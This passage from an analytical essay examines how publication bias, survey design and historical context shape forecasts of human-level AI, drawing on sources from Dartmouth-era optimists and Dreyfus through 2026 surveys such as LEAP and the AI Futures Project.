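For roughly two decades the pressure against early dates was unusually strong. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the failure of earlier optimism. He quotes Crevier's account of older researchers who realised in the 1970s that their schedule had been far too optimistic. Some of them later cautioned younger colleagues against claiming too much. The field also had a reputation to protect. Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that AI had always been on the border of respectability, "and therefore on the border of crackpottery".

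Muehlhauser found three individual forecasts from these years, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth in computer power until it matched an estimate of the human brain's power. Forecasters may have felt safer publishing a date when they had a calculation to support it.

At the 1984 panel, researchers tried to enforce this caution. McDermott, who chaired it, described a possible "AI Winter" in which start-ups failed, money vanished and everyone hurriedly renamed their research projects. He thought this unlikely, but he wanted to prevent it by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public". B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University said he used to be scared when he heard colleagues talk about cloning the human mind. An audience member from a large company said it was already trying to drop the term "AI" and was replacing "expert systems"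 with "knowledge systems". Employees of a company that avoids the term "AI" are unlikely to publish a date for human-level AI.

Not all the panelists agreed that high hopes were dangerous. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University doubted that disappointed customers would stop paying for research. He said he often had a grander idea of what a program could do than the people who wanted it. Schank feared that expectations had become too low. He thought researchers were busy with products and had forgotten that they were there to do science and that they were nowhere near a solution.

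Schank's complaint suggests another reason for the silence, which is that researchers had moved to narrower problems. Muehlhauser quotes Nilsson's recollection that AI turned from general problem solvers to expert programs in the 1970s because building general intelligence was very hard. A researcher who designs a program to configure computers has no need to say when machines will match people, embarrassed or not. Others had probably stopped believing in early dates. The gap in the published record would look the same whether researchers hid their optimism out of embarrassment or had become less optimistic.

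Sounding alarmist can also invite ridicule. M. Mitchell Waldrop, who represented Science magazine on the panel, urged researchers to take seriously the public's fears about surveillance and lost jobs, but added that he wasn't asking anyone to go around crying "chicken little". Someone who expects dangerous machines in ten years risks more ridicule than someone who expects them in a century, so a near date gives people a reason to keep quiet as well as a reason to speak.

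### How honest forecasts can give a misleading median

All these pressures change the chance that a forecast gets published, and a simple formula shows what that does to the record:

g(d) ∝ f(d) × p(d)

Here d is the distance of a forecast, f(d) is how common that distance is among people's beliefs, p(d) is the chance that someone who holds the belief gets it published, and g(d) is how common the distance is among published forecasts. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If p(d) is the same at every distance, the published forecasts match the beliefs, even if hardly anyone publishes.

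The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that people's beliefs about the distance to human-level AI have a median of 40 years and follow a *log-normal* distribution, which means that the logarithms of the distances form a bell curve. If the standard deviation of the natural logarithms is 0.8, about two-thirds of people expect human-level AI in between 18 and 89 years. Suppose also that the chance of publication is proportional to d^(−0.5), where d is the distance in years. Someone who expects AI in 10 years is then twice as likely to be published as someone who expects it in 40, and four times as likely as someone who expects it in 160.

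To find the published median, let x be the natural logarithm of the distance. Beliefs follow a bell curve in x with its centre at ln 40, and the chance of publication is proportional to e^(−0.5x). Multiplying the two gives

exp(−(x − ln 40)² / (2 × 0.8²)) × exp(−0.5x),

and completing the square turns this into another bell curve of the same width, with its centre at

ln 40 − 0.5 × 0.8² = ln 40 − 0.32.

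The published median is therefore 40 × e^(−0.32), or about 29 years. It is 11 years too early, though nobody has misreported a belief.

If forecasters find early dates embarrassing to publish, the exponent can be positive instead of negative, making later dates more likely to be published. The last column of this table uses the same beliefs but makes the probability of publication proportional to d^(+0.5).

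| | Beliefs | Published when early dates sell | Published when early dates embarrass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median distance | 40 years | 29 years | 55 years |
| AI within 20 years | 19% | 32% | 10% |
| AI more than 100 years away | 13% | 6% | 23% |

Someone comparing the forecasts published in two such periods would conclude that the typical forecaster had become 26 years more pessimistic, even though no one had changed their mind. Something like this could have happened between the 1960s and the 1980s, though the real exponents are unknown and some researchers certainly did change their minds.

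The bias grows with the amount of disagreement. The shift in the logarithm is 0.5 times the square of the spread, so under the original rule the published median would be 37 years with a spread of 0.4 and about 19 years with a spread of 1.2. If everyone held the same belief, selection would not bias the dates. Astronomers, for example, could publish only their most exciting eclipse predictions and still give the right dates. Forecasts of human-level AI, however, often differ by fifty years or more.

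In Bostrom's sweet spot, forecasts that put AI 20 years away are the most likely to be published, and shorter or longer ones are less likely. Suppose the chance of publication follows a bell curve in the logarithm of the number of years, with its peak at 20 years and the same spread as the beliefs. The published median is then about 28 years, almost the same as when publication simply favours early dates, but only 3% of published forecasts put AI within ten years, compared with 9%.

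### Selection and exaggeration

Winston was describing exaggeration rather than selection. Exaggeration happens when a person who expects human-level AI in 40 years tells a funder or a reporter that it will take 29. If everyone in the example published and shortened their true estimate by 27%, the published forecasts would have a median of 29 years and a spread of 0.8, exactly as they did under selection. No statistic calculated from the published dates could be used to distinguish exaggeration from selection.

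How to interpret a particular forecast depends on why the published dates are early. If the only reason is that early forecasts are more likely to be published, each forecaster is honestly stating what they believe, and the mistake is to treat that forecast as typical. If forecasters exaggerate, readers need to adjust each date.

Other kinds of evidence can help to separate selection from exaggeration. Surveys reduce selection, but people who exaggerate to reporters may also exaggerate on a questionnaire. Private letters are useful because their writers have less of an audience to impress. McCarthy was unwilling to name a date both in his 1972 letter to Michie and in his memo for funders a year later, so he at least doesn't seem to have told colleagues one thing and funders another.

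People may bias their forecasts even when they have no reporter or funder to please. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) examined predictions on Metaculus and found that forecasters gave substantially inflated probabilities when an event could occur early. The explanation is that a question such as "Will this happen before 2030?" can turn out "yes" on any day but "no" only at the end, so forecasters who want to be proved right soon have a reason to lean towards "yes". The study concludes that there is limited practical scope for removing this incentive. It concerns forecasts in general, so it doesn't show how much the incentive has shifted dates for human-level AI. But the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor has the same form, since Kurzweil could win at any time and Kapor has to wait until the end of 2029, so the 85% on Metaculus may be a little too high.

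## How far public statements differ from surveys

People who volunteer a forecast usually think others will want to hear it, but survey respondents don't need that reason to answer, whether their forecast is five years or 50. If both kinds of forecast come from similar people, the gap between their median dates is an estimate of publication bias. AI Impacts has used this comparison to measure how far public statements lean towards early dates.

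For the estimate to hold, the two groups must differ only in their willingness to speak publicly, and they must be forecasting the same kind of machine at about the same time. People who ignore the questionnaire must hold much the same views as people who return it. Respondents must also be as candid on the questionnaire as they are in print, or the gap will include exaggeration as well as selection.

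Armstrong and Sotala made an early comparison of public statements and surveys, and found later forecast dates in the survey data. AI Impacts objects that all of the survey data came from Michie's poll, while most of the public statements they used came from recent decades. The forty years between the two could have produced the difference.

### Seven surveys and the MIRI dataset

AI Impacts matched seven surveys with public statements by the most similar groups of people in its edited MIRI dataset, using the minimum probable year for each statement. When a survey's participants came from two groups, it gave the range between the two groups' medians.

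| Survey | Similar group in the dataset | Median of statements | Median of survey | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel's interviews, AI researchers | AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | +11 |
| Kruel's interviews, AGI researchers | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | −2 |
| AGI-09, a 2009 conference | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2040 | +7 |
| FHI, a 2011 conference | AGI researchers and others | 2033–2062 | 2050 | in range |
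| Klein, an informal poll from 2007 | Others and futurists | 2030–2062 | 2050 | in range |
| AI@50, a 2006 conference | AI researchers and others | 2051–2062 | 2056 | in range |
| Bainbridge | Others | 2062 | 2085 | +23 |

AI Impacts summarises these results in three ways: surveys give dates "roughly a decade" later than statements, the difference is "roughly 0-2 decade", and the bias probably makes the median statement "less than a decade" too early. The four exact differences average just under ten years, which fits the first summary. Using the midpoint of each range for the other three surveys, the average over all seven is about six years, which fits the third. But AI Impacts supports the third summary by saying that survey medians are rarely more than a decade later, and two of its four exact differences are more than a decade.

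The biggest difference, the one for Bainbridge's survey, may be a mistake. AI Impacts compares the survey with a median of 2062 for "others", but the project's page about the dataset lists the median for "others" since 2000 as 2101. AI Impacts doesn't explain the discrepancy. If 2101 is used, the survey's median is 16 years earlier than that of the matching statements instead of 23 years later, and the average of the four exact differences falls to zero. Only six people made the statements in this group, so one or two of them can move its median by decades.

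Some of the survey dates are also uncertain. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) includes the voting results from AI@50, a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop. The organisers asked when machines could first simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never". The median answer was therefore later than 2056, possibly much later, and AI Impacts' figure is only the earliest it could be. A later date would put this survey above AI Impacts' range and widen the gap between surveys and public statements.

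The gap between AGI-09 and the public statements depends on the milestone. The survey's 21 respondents gave median dates of 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam, 2040 for passing a Turing test and 2045 for doing Nobel-level research. Those dates are 3 years earlier, 7 years later and 12 years later than the statements' 2033.

Two other flaws probably make the gap look smaller than it is. First, Kruel's interviews seem to have supplied most of the dataset's recent researcher forecasts, and they are also in the list of surveys, so the first two rows partly compare his interviewees with themselves. Second, a minimum probable year is only an upper limit on the date the speaker has in mind, whereas surveys more often ask directly for the year by which AI has a 50% chance of arriving.

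Müller and Bostrom's own survey of 2012 and 2013 provides a check without the double counting on the survey side. They asked for the year by which a machine would have a 50% chance of being able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median was 2040 for people at conferences on general AI, seven years later than in AGI researchers' public statements. For the 100 most-cited AI authors, it was 2050, one year earlier than in other AI researchers' statements.

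The form of the question could produce a gap between public statements and surveys even if the two groups of people were identical. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report an experiment within their 2023 survey. They asked half the respondents how likely AI was by given years, and the other half in what year AI would reach given probabilities. The first group put a 50% chance of AI 34 years away, the second put it 17 years away, and the combined result was 24 years. People who volunteer a forecast usually name a year, as the second group did. If they held the same views as the respondents, their statements could still look about seven years more optimistic than the combined survey result.

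AI Impacts called its comparison rough, and "0-2 decade" is the most defensible of its three summaries. The data are consistent with either a bias of about ten years or no bias.

### AGI researchers and other AI researchers

In public statements, AGI researchers predicted AI 18 years sooner than other AI researchers did, a larger gap than the typical one between statements and surveys. For almost any date this century, the share who predicted AI by then was at least 20 percentage points higher among AGI researchers. AI Impacts didn't check whether this was because the AGI researchers' forecasts were older.

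Surveys also show a gap between groups of forecasters, so selective publication can't be the only cause. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, people at the AGI conferences gave a median date ten years earlier than the most-cited authors did, although both groups answered the same question within six months of each other. In Kruel's interviews, the gap was 31 years. These differences reflect who enters a field and what they learn there.

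AGI researchers made 13 of the 41 public statements since 2000, far more than their share of the AI profession. If they speak publicly more often because they predict more exciting dates, that is publication bias, but comparing statements and surveys only among similar people, such as AGI researchers, removes it from the estimate. The forecasts in a dataset of public statements can therefore be much more optimistic than those of the profession, even when statements and surveys agree within every group.

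### The same comparison in 2026

The gap is much larger between recent public forecasts and a recent survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of LEAP's eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

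LEAP's experts forecast when a commercially available AI would be able to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI had to do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they did agree, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

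The year 2050 is easy to misread as the date by which experts think AI is more likely than not. It applies only to the 80% of cases in which the panel agrees this century. The overall chance is

- by 2050: 80% × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 80% × 75% = 60%.

The 50% point is halfway between these, so a straight line reaches it in about 2057. This is approximate because it combines medians from separate answers and the true curve may not be straight. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year if the panel agrees was 2047, so their overall median is also later than 2047.

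Panellists were also forecasting each other's opinions. An expert who expects the machine in 2045 and three years of argument about whether it qualifies should answer 2048. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal shows how this can distort answers, using an earlier question about whether AI progress would be "rapid" by 2030. An expert might give rapid progress a 23% chance, and think the panel would announce it 90% of the time if it had happened and 20% of the time if it hadn't. That expert should give a 36% chance that the panel will announce it. The Institute uses such questions because it can score the answers later, but the answers aren't quite what the experts believe about AI.

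The public forecasts are far earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the views of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. On 10 November 2026 they all expected that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their even-odds date for this broader milestone is therefore around the end of 2027, roughly 30 years before LEAP's.

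Other public forecasters are more cautious. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, gives AI a 25% chance of being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data inside OpenAI and Google that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than influential forecasts imply. Because his argument is about task length, someone collecting forecasts couldn't easily convert it into a year for human-level AI.

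### Why most of the 30 years is something else

The timing of the forecasts explains a little of the gap. LEAP's round closed in May, six months before METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland's median forecast for an AI that could replace the best researchers then moved from about 2030 to 2027. In August, his group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved its dates only slightly earlier. LEAP's experts may also have changed their minds since their round closed.

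The definitions also differ, with opposing effects on the gap. Outperforming the top experts is harder than outperforming a professional at the 90th percentile, so a common target would probably widen the gap. But LEAP's system must be on sale at a limited price, and most of the panel must agree that it qualifies. A company could have a powerful enough model for some time before the model met those conditions.

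The biggest difference is probably who was forecasting. A February 2026 survey of people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and related risks offers a closer comparison, because its respondents are the kind of people who make these public forecasts. They gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median of the 59 answers was 2033, and the middle half ranged from 2031 to 2036.

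| Forecasters | Kind of forecast | What the AI could do | Year with about a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Survey | Outperform strong professionals in non-physical work | 2057 |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Survey | Automate over 90% of jobs, including physical ones | 2033 |
| Astral Codex Ten | Statement | Do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Statement | Outperform top experts at virtually all tasks | End of 2027 |

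The difference between the two surveys accounts for about 24 of the 30 years. Publication bias can't explain that part directly, since both groups answered questionnaires. Some of it comes from the form of LEAP's question, but much of it must come from who was polled. People who expect AI soon are more likely to become leaders in AI safety, and those who think it is far off have less reason to attend such a summit. This selection would be a serious fault in a survey of all AI experts, but it is useful here because the public forecasters were selected in much the same way.

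The remaining gap between the safety leaders and the AI Futures Project is about five years. Lifland's own forecast moved by three years in November because of evidence that wasn't available in February. Some of the safety leaders said that including physical jobs had made their dates later, and one estimated that the dates for computer work alone would be one to three years earlier. Together, these two factors could explain nearly all of the gap. Alexander's median is a year later than the safety leaders', even though he chose an easier target.

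There is still some sign of bias in which forecasts become famous. The earliest median among the 59 safety leaders was 2027, and three-quarters of them gave 2031 or later. News readers would have seen the early end of that range far more often. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) begins with Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, saying the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027. It also quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, on a "reasonable chance" of mass deaths or the overthrow of the government within six months. The article then calls an overthrow that soon an outlier and puts the community's consensus on such extreme risks at a few years away, but quoting only the consensus would probably have made the opening less interesting.

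In this community, then, publication bias seems to shift forecasts by a few years rather than a few decades. But the safety leaders' survey included only people who agreed to make their answers public, and some of the public forecasters could have been among them, which would repeat the problem with Kruel's interviews.

### People who don't answer surveys

Surveys have their own selection bias if people with certain views are more likely to respond. Müller and Bostrom tried to prevent this by asking researchers to answer "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". But 65% of those asked at the AGI conferences responded, compared with 29% of the most-cited authors and 10% of the members of a Greek AI association.

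People from the AGI conferences made up 20% of those invited to the survey but 42% of those who answered. Their median forecast was 2040, while the medians of the other three groups were between 2048 and 2050. The median for all respondents was also 2040. It would probably have been later if all four groups had responded at the same rate, so this survey had some of the bias towards early dates that surveys are supposed to avoid.

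Grace and colleagues checked more thoroughly whether respondents differed from non-respondents. They offered $50 and kept the invitation vague so that people couldn't easily decide whether to take part based on their opinions, but only 15% of the AI authors they contacted in 2023 responded. They then looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

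Most of these traits had no clear relation to people's forecasts. The exception was education in Asia, which was associated with a predicted date 11 years earlier. Giving researchers from Asia their full weight would bring the overall date forward by only about a year. Grace and colleagues also found that just 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when such AI would arrive, so enthusiasts can't have dominated the results. The check couldn't cover differences that leave no public trace, which may include whether a researcher finds the question silly.

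### How to isolate the effect

A better study would compare public and private forecasts from the same people. Researchers could give everyone who published at the main AI conferences in one year the same definition, and ask them privately for the year by which AI has a 50% chance of meeting it. They could then search for every public forecast those people made around the same time. The people searching shouldn't know the private answers, and they should record statements such as "not before 2050" as well as dates.

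Two comparisons could separate selection from exaggeration, which existing data mix together. Researchers could measure selection by checking whether people who had spoken publicly gave earlier dates in private than people who hadn't. If the same person gave an earlier date in public than in private, that would suggest exaggeration. Making the first comparison both within groups, such as AGI researchers, and across the whole field would show how much of the bias comes from some groups speaking more often.

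Such a study wouldn't have to be impossibly large. In the earlier invented example, selection cut the median distance from 40 years to 29, a shift of 0.32 in its natural logarithm, and beliefs had a spread of 0.8. Suppose that one researcher in twenty has published a date. For an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% level, the number of published forecasters needed is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.8² × (1 + 1/19) / 0.32² ≈ 52,

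or roughly 1,000 respondents in all. In 2023, Grace and colleagues got 1,714 usable answers to their main question about human-level AI. The harder problem is privacy, because they had promised anonymity, and matching private answers to public statements requires names.

The study could also find early forecasts that never reached the public. Kokotajlo published a forecast of AI progress up to 2026 before he joined OpenAI, and promised a sequel. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the company limited how much he could speculate in public, and the sequel didn't appear until after he left in 2024. A private questionnaire could have recorded his predicted dates while he still worked there.

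## Whether the early optimism was unreasonable at the time

A forecast can be wrong without being unreasonable. It is reasonable to predict that a fair die won't land on six, even though that prediction will be wrong one time in six. To judge the optimists of the 1950s and 1960s, we need to know what evidence they had and how sure they were. A researcher who gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 1980 made a much smaller mistake than one who was certain of it.

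### What encouraged the optimists

The first programs did surprisingly well. In 1956 a program written at Los Alamos beat a beginner at chess on a reduced board. Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous work of mathematical logic. Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that learned from experience and beat a former Connecticut champion. Even Dreyfus (1965), who attacked the field in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, called the early work on games very impressive.

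It wasn't foolish to expect this to continue. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop had often turned a complicated problem into a simple model and then into a working machine. Computers already did calculations that only very skilled people could do. Nobody had yet discovered that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines, so there was no particular reason to think that understanding English would be harder than advanced arithmetic. Many researchers also believed that chess contained the core of human thought, which would have meant that a program that could beat a beginner was already progress toward general intelligence.

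Forecasters also had no record of past failures to learn from. Muehlhauser notes that long-range forecasting had more prestige in the 1950s and 1960s than it has now, and that the best-known studies of how badly experts forecast came decades later. An outsider who heard Simon or Minsky give a date had less reason to discount it than one would today.

There were grounds for doubt even in 1955. Armstrong and colleagues mention that the early successes might have been the easy part. The IBM 701, a leading computer of the day, had 73,728 bits of memory, or about nine kilobytes. Anyone who expected such a machine to think had to assume that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary. Armstrong and colleagues think this assumption was not obviously right or wrong at the time.

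### Shannon and Pierce

Claude Shannon's views changed with the evidence. AI Impacts' *Early Views of AI* includes a list he published in 1950 of possible developments "in the immediate future", including machines that could translate languages. Five years later he signed the Dartmouth proposal. In 1961 he told a panel that attempts to simulate thought had met with only qualified success. He thought translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer, in which no single component had a simple job of its own, and that designing one might be very difficult and require "very penetrating insights".

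In 1963 Shannon called the results of machine translation mediocre. He thought really good translation would require some notion of meaning, which would be a formidable step. He also compared the brain's roughly ten billion neurons (the modern estimate is 86 billion) with the few thousand in the largest simulated networks, a difference of a factor of a few million. A reader in 1963 couldn't know how fast computers would improve, but even if capacity doubled every two years, closing that gap would take more than forty years. Optimists could answer that a clever program wouldn't need to copy the brain.

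Shannon expected remarkable advances within ten or twenty years in *heuristic programming*, which gives a computer rules of thumb so that it doesn't have to try every possibility. He also warned that technological prophecies are usually too conservative. But he gave no date for human-level AI and thought the problem of machines smarter than people was far off.

John Pierce of Bell Labs was more sceptical than Shannon, and he told the 1961 panel that he was no expert on computers. McCarthy objected that Pierce's picture was "almost completely false" because it was based on the computers of the day. That was a fair criticism. Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a 2015 smartphone is 2.9 million times faster than the IBM 704 they were discussing. Minsky went further and said that even the 704, with more memory, could possibly match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it.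 Pierce replied to McCarthy point by point and said he was not at all converted, adding that people enjoy talking about future events that nobody can prove won't happen.

So a non-expert could listen to two of the most optimistic people in the field and remain unconvinced. Pierce didn't have a better forecast, though. He was reasonable to admit this, but the admission didn't help anyone deciding how much to spend on AI.

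Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, told readers of the business magazine Fortune that AI researchers disagreed "widely and acrimoniously" about what they expected to do and even about what they had done. Minsky predicted that computers would in many ways be smarter than people in thirty years. Simon stood by his 1957 forecast that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, though only three years remained and the best programs played little better than an advanced novice. Samuel insisted that machines could do only what people understood well enough to teach them. John Kelly of Bell Labs and Oliver Selfridge of MIT compared the field to pioneers who had tested their axes on twigs and didn't know how wide the continent was.

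A careful reader of the article would also have found bad arguments for caution. Burck reported an estimate that duplicating the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, at five cents per cell and one cent per connection. But he also wrote that the brain has about 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, which would cost about $10 billion at those prices. The estimate was therefore too high by a factor of roughly 100 million.

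### Dreyfus and the limits of 1960s programs

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who taught at MIT, made the most detailed case against the optimists. He wrote his report for RAND, which published it in December 1965. He described a pattern that he found throughout AI, in which early success on simple tasks led to bold claims and then to unexpected difficulties. Although it was too soon to test forecasts of human-level AI, several narrower forecasts had already fallen due:

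- In 1957 the translation researcher Edwin Reifler expected a device that could read a whole page at a glance in about two years. Around 1959 the best estimate for a reliable print reader was five years. By 1965 there was still no versatile one in sight.
- In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, who had written a program that proved theorems in geometry, wrote that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in three years. They weren't.
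- In 1960 the chess program by Newell, Shaw and Simon lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Dreyfus wrote that it had not improved since.

He also noted that five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years and had mainly learned how complicated language is. So by 1965 an observer had a record of failed forecasts to learn from, though it covered only a few years and narrow tasks.

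Dreyfus thought the failures all occurred because the programs lacked abilities that people have. A chess player notices that a rook is undefended before working out any moves, because things at the edge of attention guide where the player looks. A person solving a problem can see which features matter. Someone reading an ambiguous sentence uses the context to understand each word, even though the other words in that context also need interpreting.

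He argued that programmers couldn't supply these abilities by writing more rules. A person betting on a horse race usually considers the horse's age, jockey and past results, but the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's recent fight with the owner could also matter. A program that checks every fact that might be relevant will never finish, while one that checks only a fixed list will sometimes miss the fact that matters most.

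He therefore expected computers to make progress on simple association and on games such as checkers, which they could play largely by calculation. He thought that they could do only a little in games like chess and Go, where the possibilities multiply too fast, and that everyday language and recognizing varied patterns were beyond them.

This was very good as a criticism of the methods of the day. Muehlhauser expected to dislike the report but concluded that its criticisms were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong and colleagues agree, and single out his understanding of why ambiguity would be so hard for computers. Programs built from hand-written rules did stall on language and vision, and the systems that eventually handled both well learned from huge amounts of data.

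But Dreyfus went too far when he concluded that the boundary was near and that nobody could make direct progress towards building intelligent machines. He thought that would require non-digital computers. Digital computers went on to beat the best players at chess and Go and to translate well between languages. Muehlhauser defends him by saying that "digital computer" was his loose term for a computer programmed with the methods of the 1960s. Some passages don't fit this reading. Dreyfus wrote that a digital computer lacks tolerance of ambiguity "by definition", so he seems to have thought that the machine itself was the obstacle.

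At least one contemporary spotted this weakness. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, an MIT draft memo, complained that Dreyfus judged all possible computers by the "puny machines" of the first decade. Papert asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better, and joked that Dreyfus's theory ignored every number between "twenty" and "enormous". He also reported that a chess program had since beaten Dreyfus. In his view the field wasn't stagnating; researchers had moved from building whole systems to solving specific technical problems, as aircraft engineers had before them.

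Papert was right that capacity mattered, but his memo gave no support to the optimists' forecasts of human-level AI within twenty years. He wrote that he was debating only the quality of Dreyfus's arguments, not the conclusions.

Four years before Dreyfus, Mortimer Taube, a librarian with a doctorate in philosophy, had attacked the field in *Computers and Common Sense*. One of his main arguments was that machine intelligence conflicts with Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, according to which any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic contains true statements it can't prove. Muehlhauser, who stopped reading after four chapters, objects that if a brain can be intelligent without violating the theorem, Taube needed to explain why a machine couldn't. Taube also argued that translation requires intuition and that computers can't have any, but he gave little reason for the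 second claim beyond Gödel's theorem.

Bardi (2024), in *Mortimer Taube's Critique of AI*, is more sympathetic and credits Taube with seeing that claims for Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, a program meant to imitate human problem solving, went well beyond the evidence. Taube warned that public acceptance and academic respectability don't guarantee that a scientific enterprise is sound. This was good advice, but it applies to any fashionable science. Unlike Dreyfus, Taube gave readers little help in working out which tasks would be hard.

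### Fifteen hours or forty

Muehlhauser tried to imagine how he would have reacted at the time. If he had spent less than 15 hours on the subject, mostly talking to optimists such as Simon and Minsky, he thinks he might well have believed them. If he had spent more than 40 hours seriously trying to estimate the pace of progress, perhaps as an analyst for a major funder, he thinks he would probably have ended up closer to the views of Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when he could have read Dreyfus.

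He made this guess already knowing how the forecasts had turned out, and he acknowledges that he will never know what reading Dreyfus is like without that knowledge. Without it, he might have assumed that the arguments contained some technical mistake, since the experts didn't think much of them, or he might never have opened a philosopher's report about computers.

Armstrong and colleagues are less confident that a reasonable person would have listened to Dreyfus. He was an outsider who flatly contradicted the experts, and such outsiders are usually wrong. Armstrong and colleagues think people in 1965 were justified in finding him somewhat implausible, but that researchers should have allowed that he might be right and watched to see whether the pattern he described continued.

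Some of the evidence doesn't depend on trusting Dreyfus, however. A reader could check whether print-reading machines had arrived on time, whatever they thought of his philosophy. Shannon was an insider, and Fortune had published the disagreement among experts. So forty hours would plausibly have been enough to remove a reader's certainty.

It is less clear that forty hours of reading would have produced an accurate view. A reader fully convinced by Dreyfus would have expected chess programs to stay bad, but one soon beat Dreyfus himself. Muehlhauser's judgement would be easier to trust if he had tried the same exercise on a technology that succeeded, such as the moon landing. Dreyfus remarks that flight to the moon was still science fiction when experts thought the print reader was five years away. If forty hours of reading in 1959 would also have made someone a sceptic about the moon landing,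 then the method mostly produces sceptics, who happened to be right about AI.

Whether the optimism was reasonable also depends on the year. In 1956 it was reasonable to think that human-level AI might take only a couple of decades, because the early results were good and nobody had tried the harder problems, though it was never reasonable to be sure of it. By 1967, when Minsky said he was convinced that a generation would be enough, machine translation had failed and Shannon and Dreyfus had published doubts. He could still have defended a one-in-four chance, but his certainty is much harder to defend.

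### How surprising are seventy years without human-level AI?

A forecast with a probability can be more or less badly wrong. The simplest way to see how badly is to assume that human-level AI has the same chance of arriving every year. If a forecaster's median distance is m years, the chance that it hasn't arrived after m years is one half, after 2m years one quarter, and so on. After T years, the chance is

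2^(−T/m).

The calculation assumes that no machine could do roughly the full range of human intellectual work by the end of 2026. The Dartmouth workshop took place 70 years earlier, in 1956.

| Median distance in 1956 | Chance of arrival each year | Chance of no human-level AI by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 6.7% | 0.8% |
| 20 years | 3.4% | 9% |
| 30 years | 2.3% | 20% |
| 50 years | 1.4% | 38% |

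A looser definition would make little difference. If the chatbots of 2023 already qualified, the wait was 67 years, and each figure for the first three rows rises by less than two percentage points.

The history of AI is strong evidence against a median of 10 years, but much weaker evidence against 20 or 30. With a median of 20 years, a wait this long had about a 9% chance, and one event that unlikely doesn't show that a forecaster was incompetent. The wait is still evidence for more cautious forecasts. Suppose that in 1956 someone thought medians of 20 and 50 years were equally plausible. The long wait was about 4.3 times as likely with a median of 50 years, so by 2026 that person should put about 81% on 50 years and 19% on 20.

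Failed forecasts of the same event are not independent evidence of bad judgement. If ten people in 1960 predict human-level AI by 1980, all ten are right or all ten are wrong, so their failure is no more surprising than one person's. A long list of failed forecasts can therefore seem to be much stronger evidence than it is, because many of them concern the same event.

The forecasters' confidence matters more than their dates. Good said in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not by the end of the century. If that means just over 50% in 35 years, and the yearly chance is constant, there was about a 30% chance that no such machine would exist by 2026, so its absence hardly refutes him. Minsky's 1967 forecast does much worse, because he was "convinced" that human-level AI would arrive within a generation. If that means 90% in 30 years, the same calculation gives only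 about a 1% chance of no human-level AI by 2026.

Assuming a constant yearly chance is also generous to people who gave narrow ranges. Good's 1970 forecast was 1994, plus or minus 10 years. With a constant yearly chance and a median of 24 years, the chance that the forecast would still be unfulfilled in 2026 is 20%. But if he meant a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 years, 2026 is 3.2 standard deviations late, and the chance is about 0.07%, nearly 300 times smaller.

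### What it means if AI is always twenty years away

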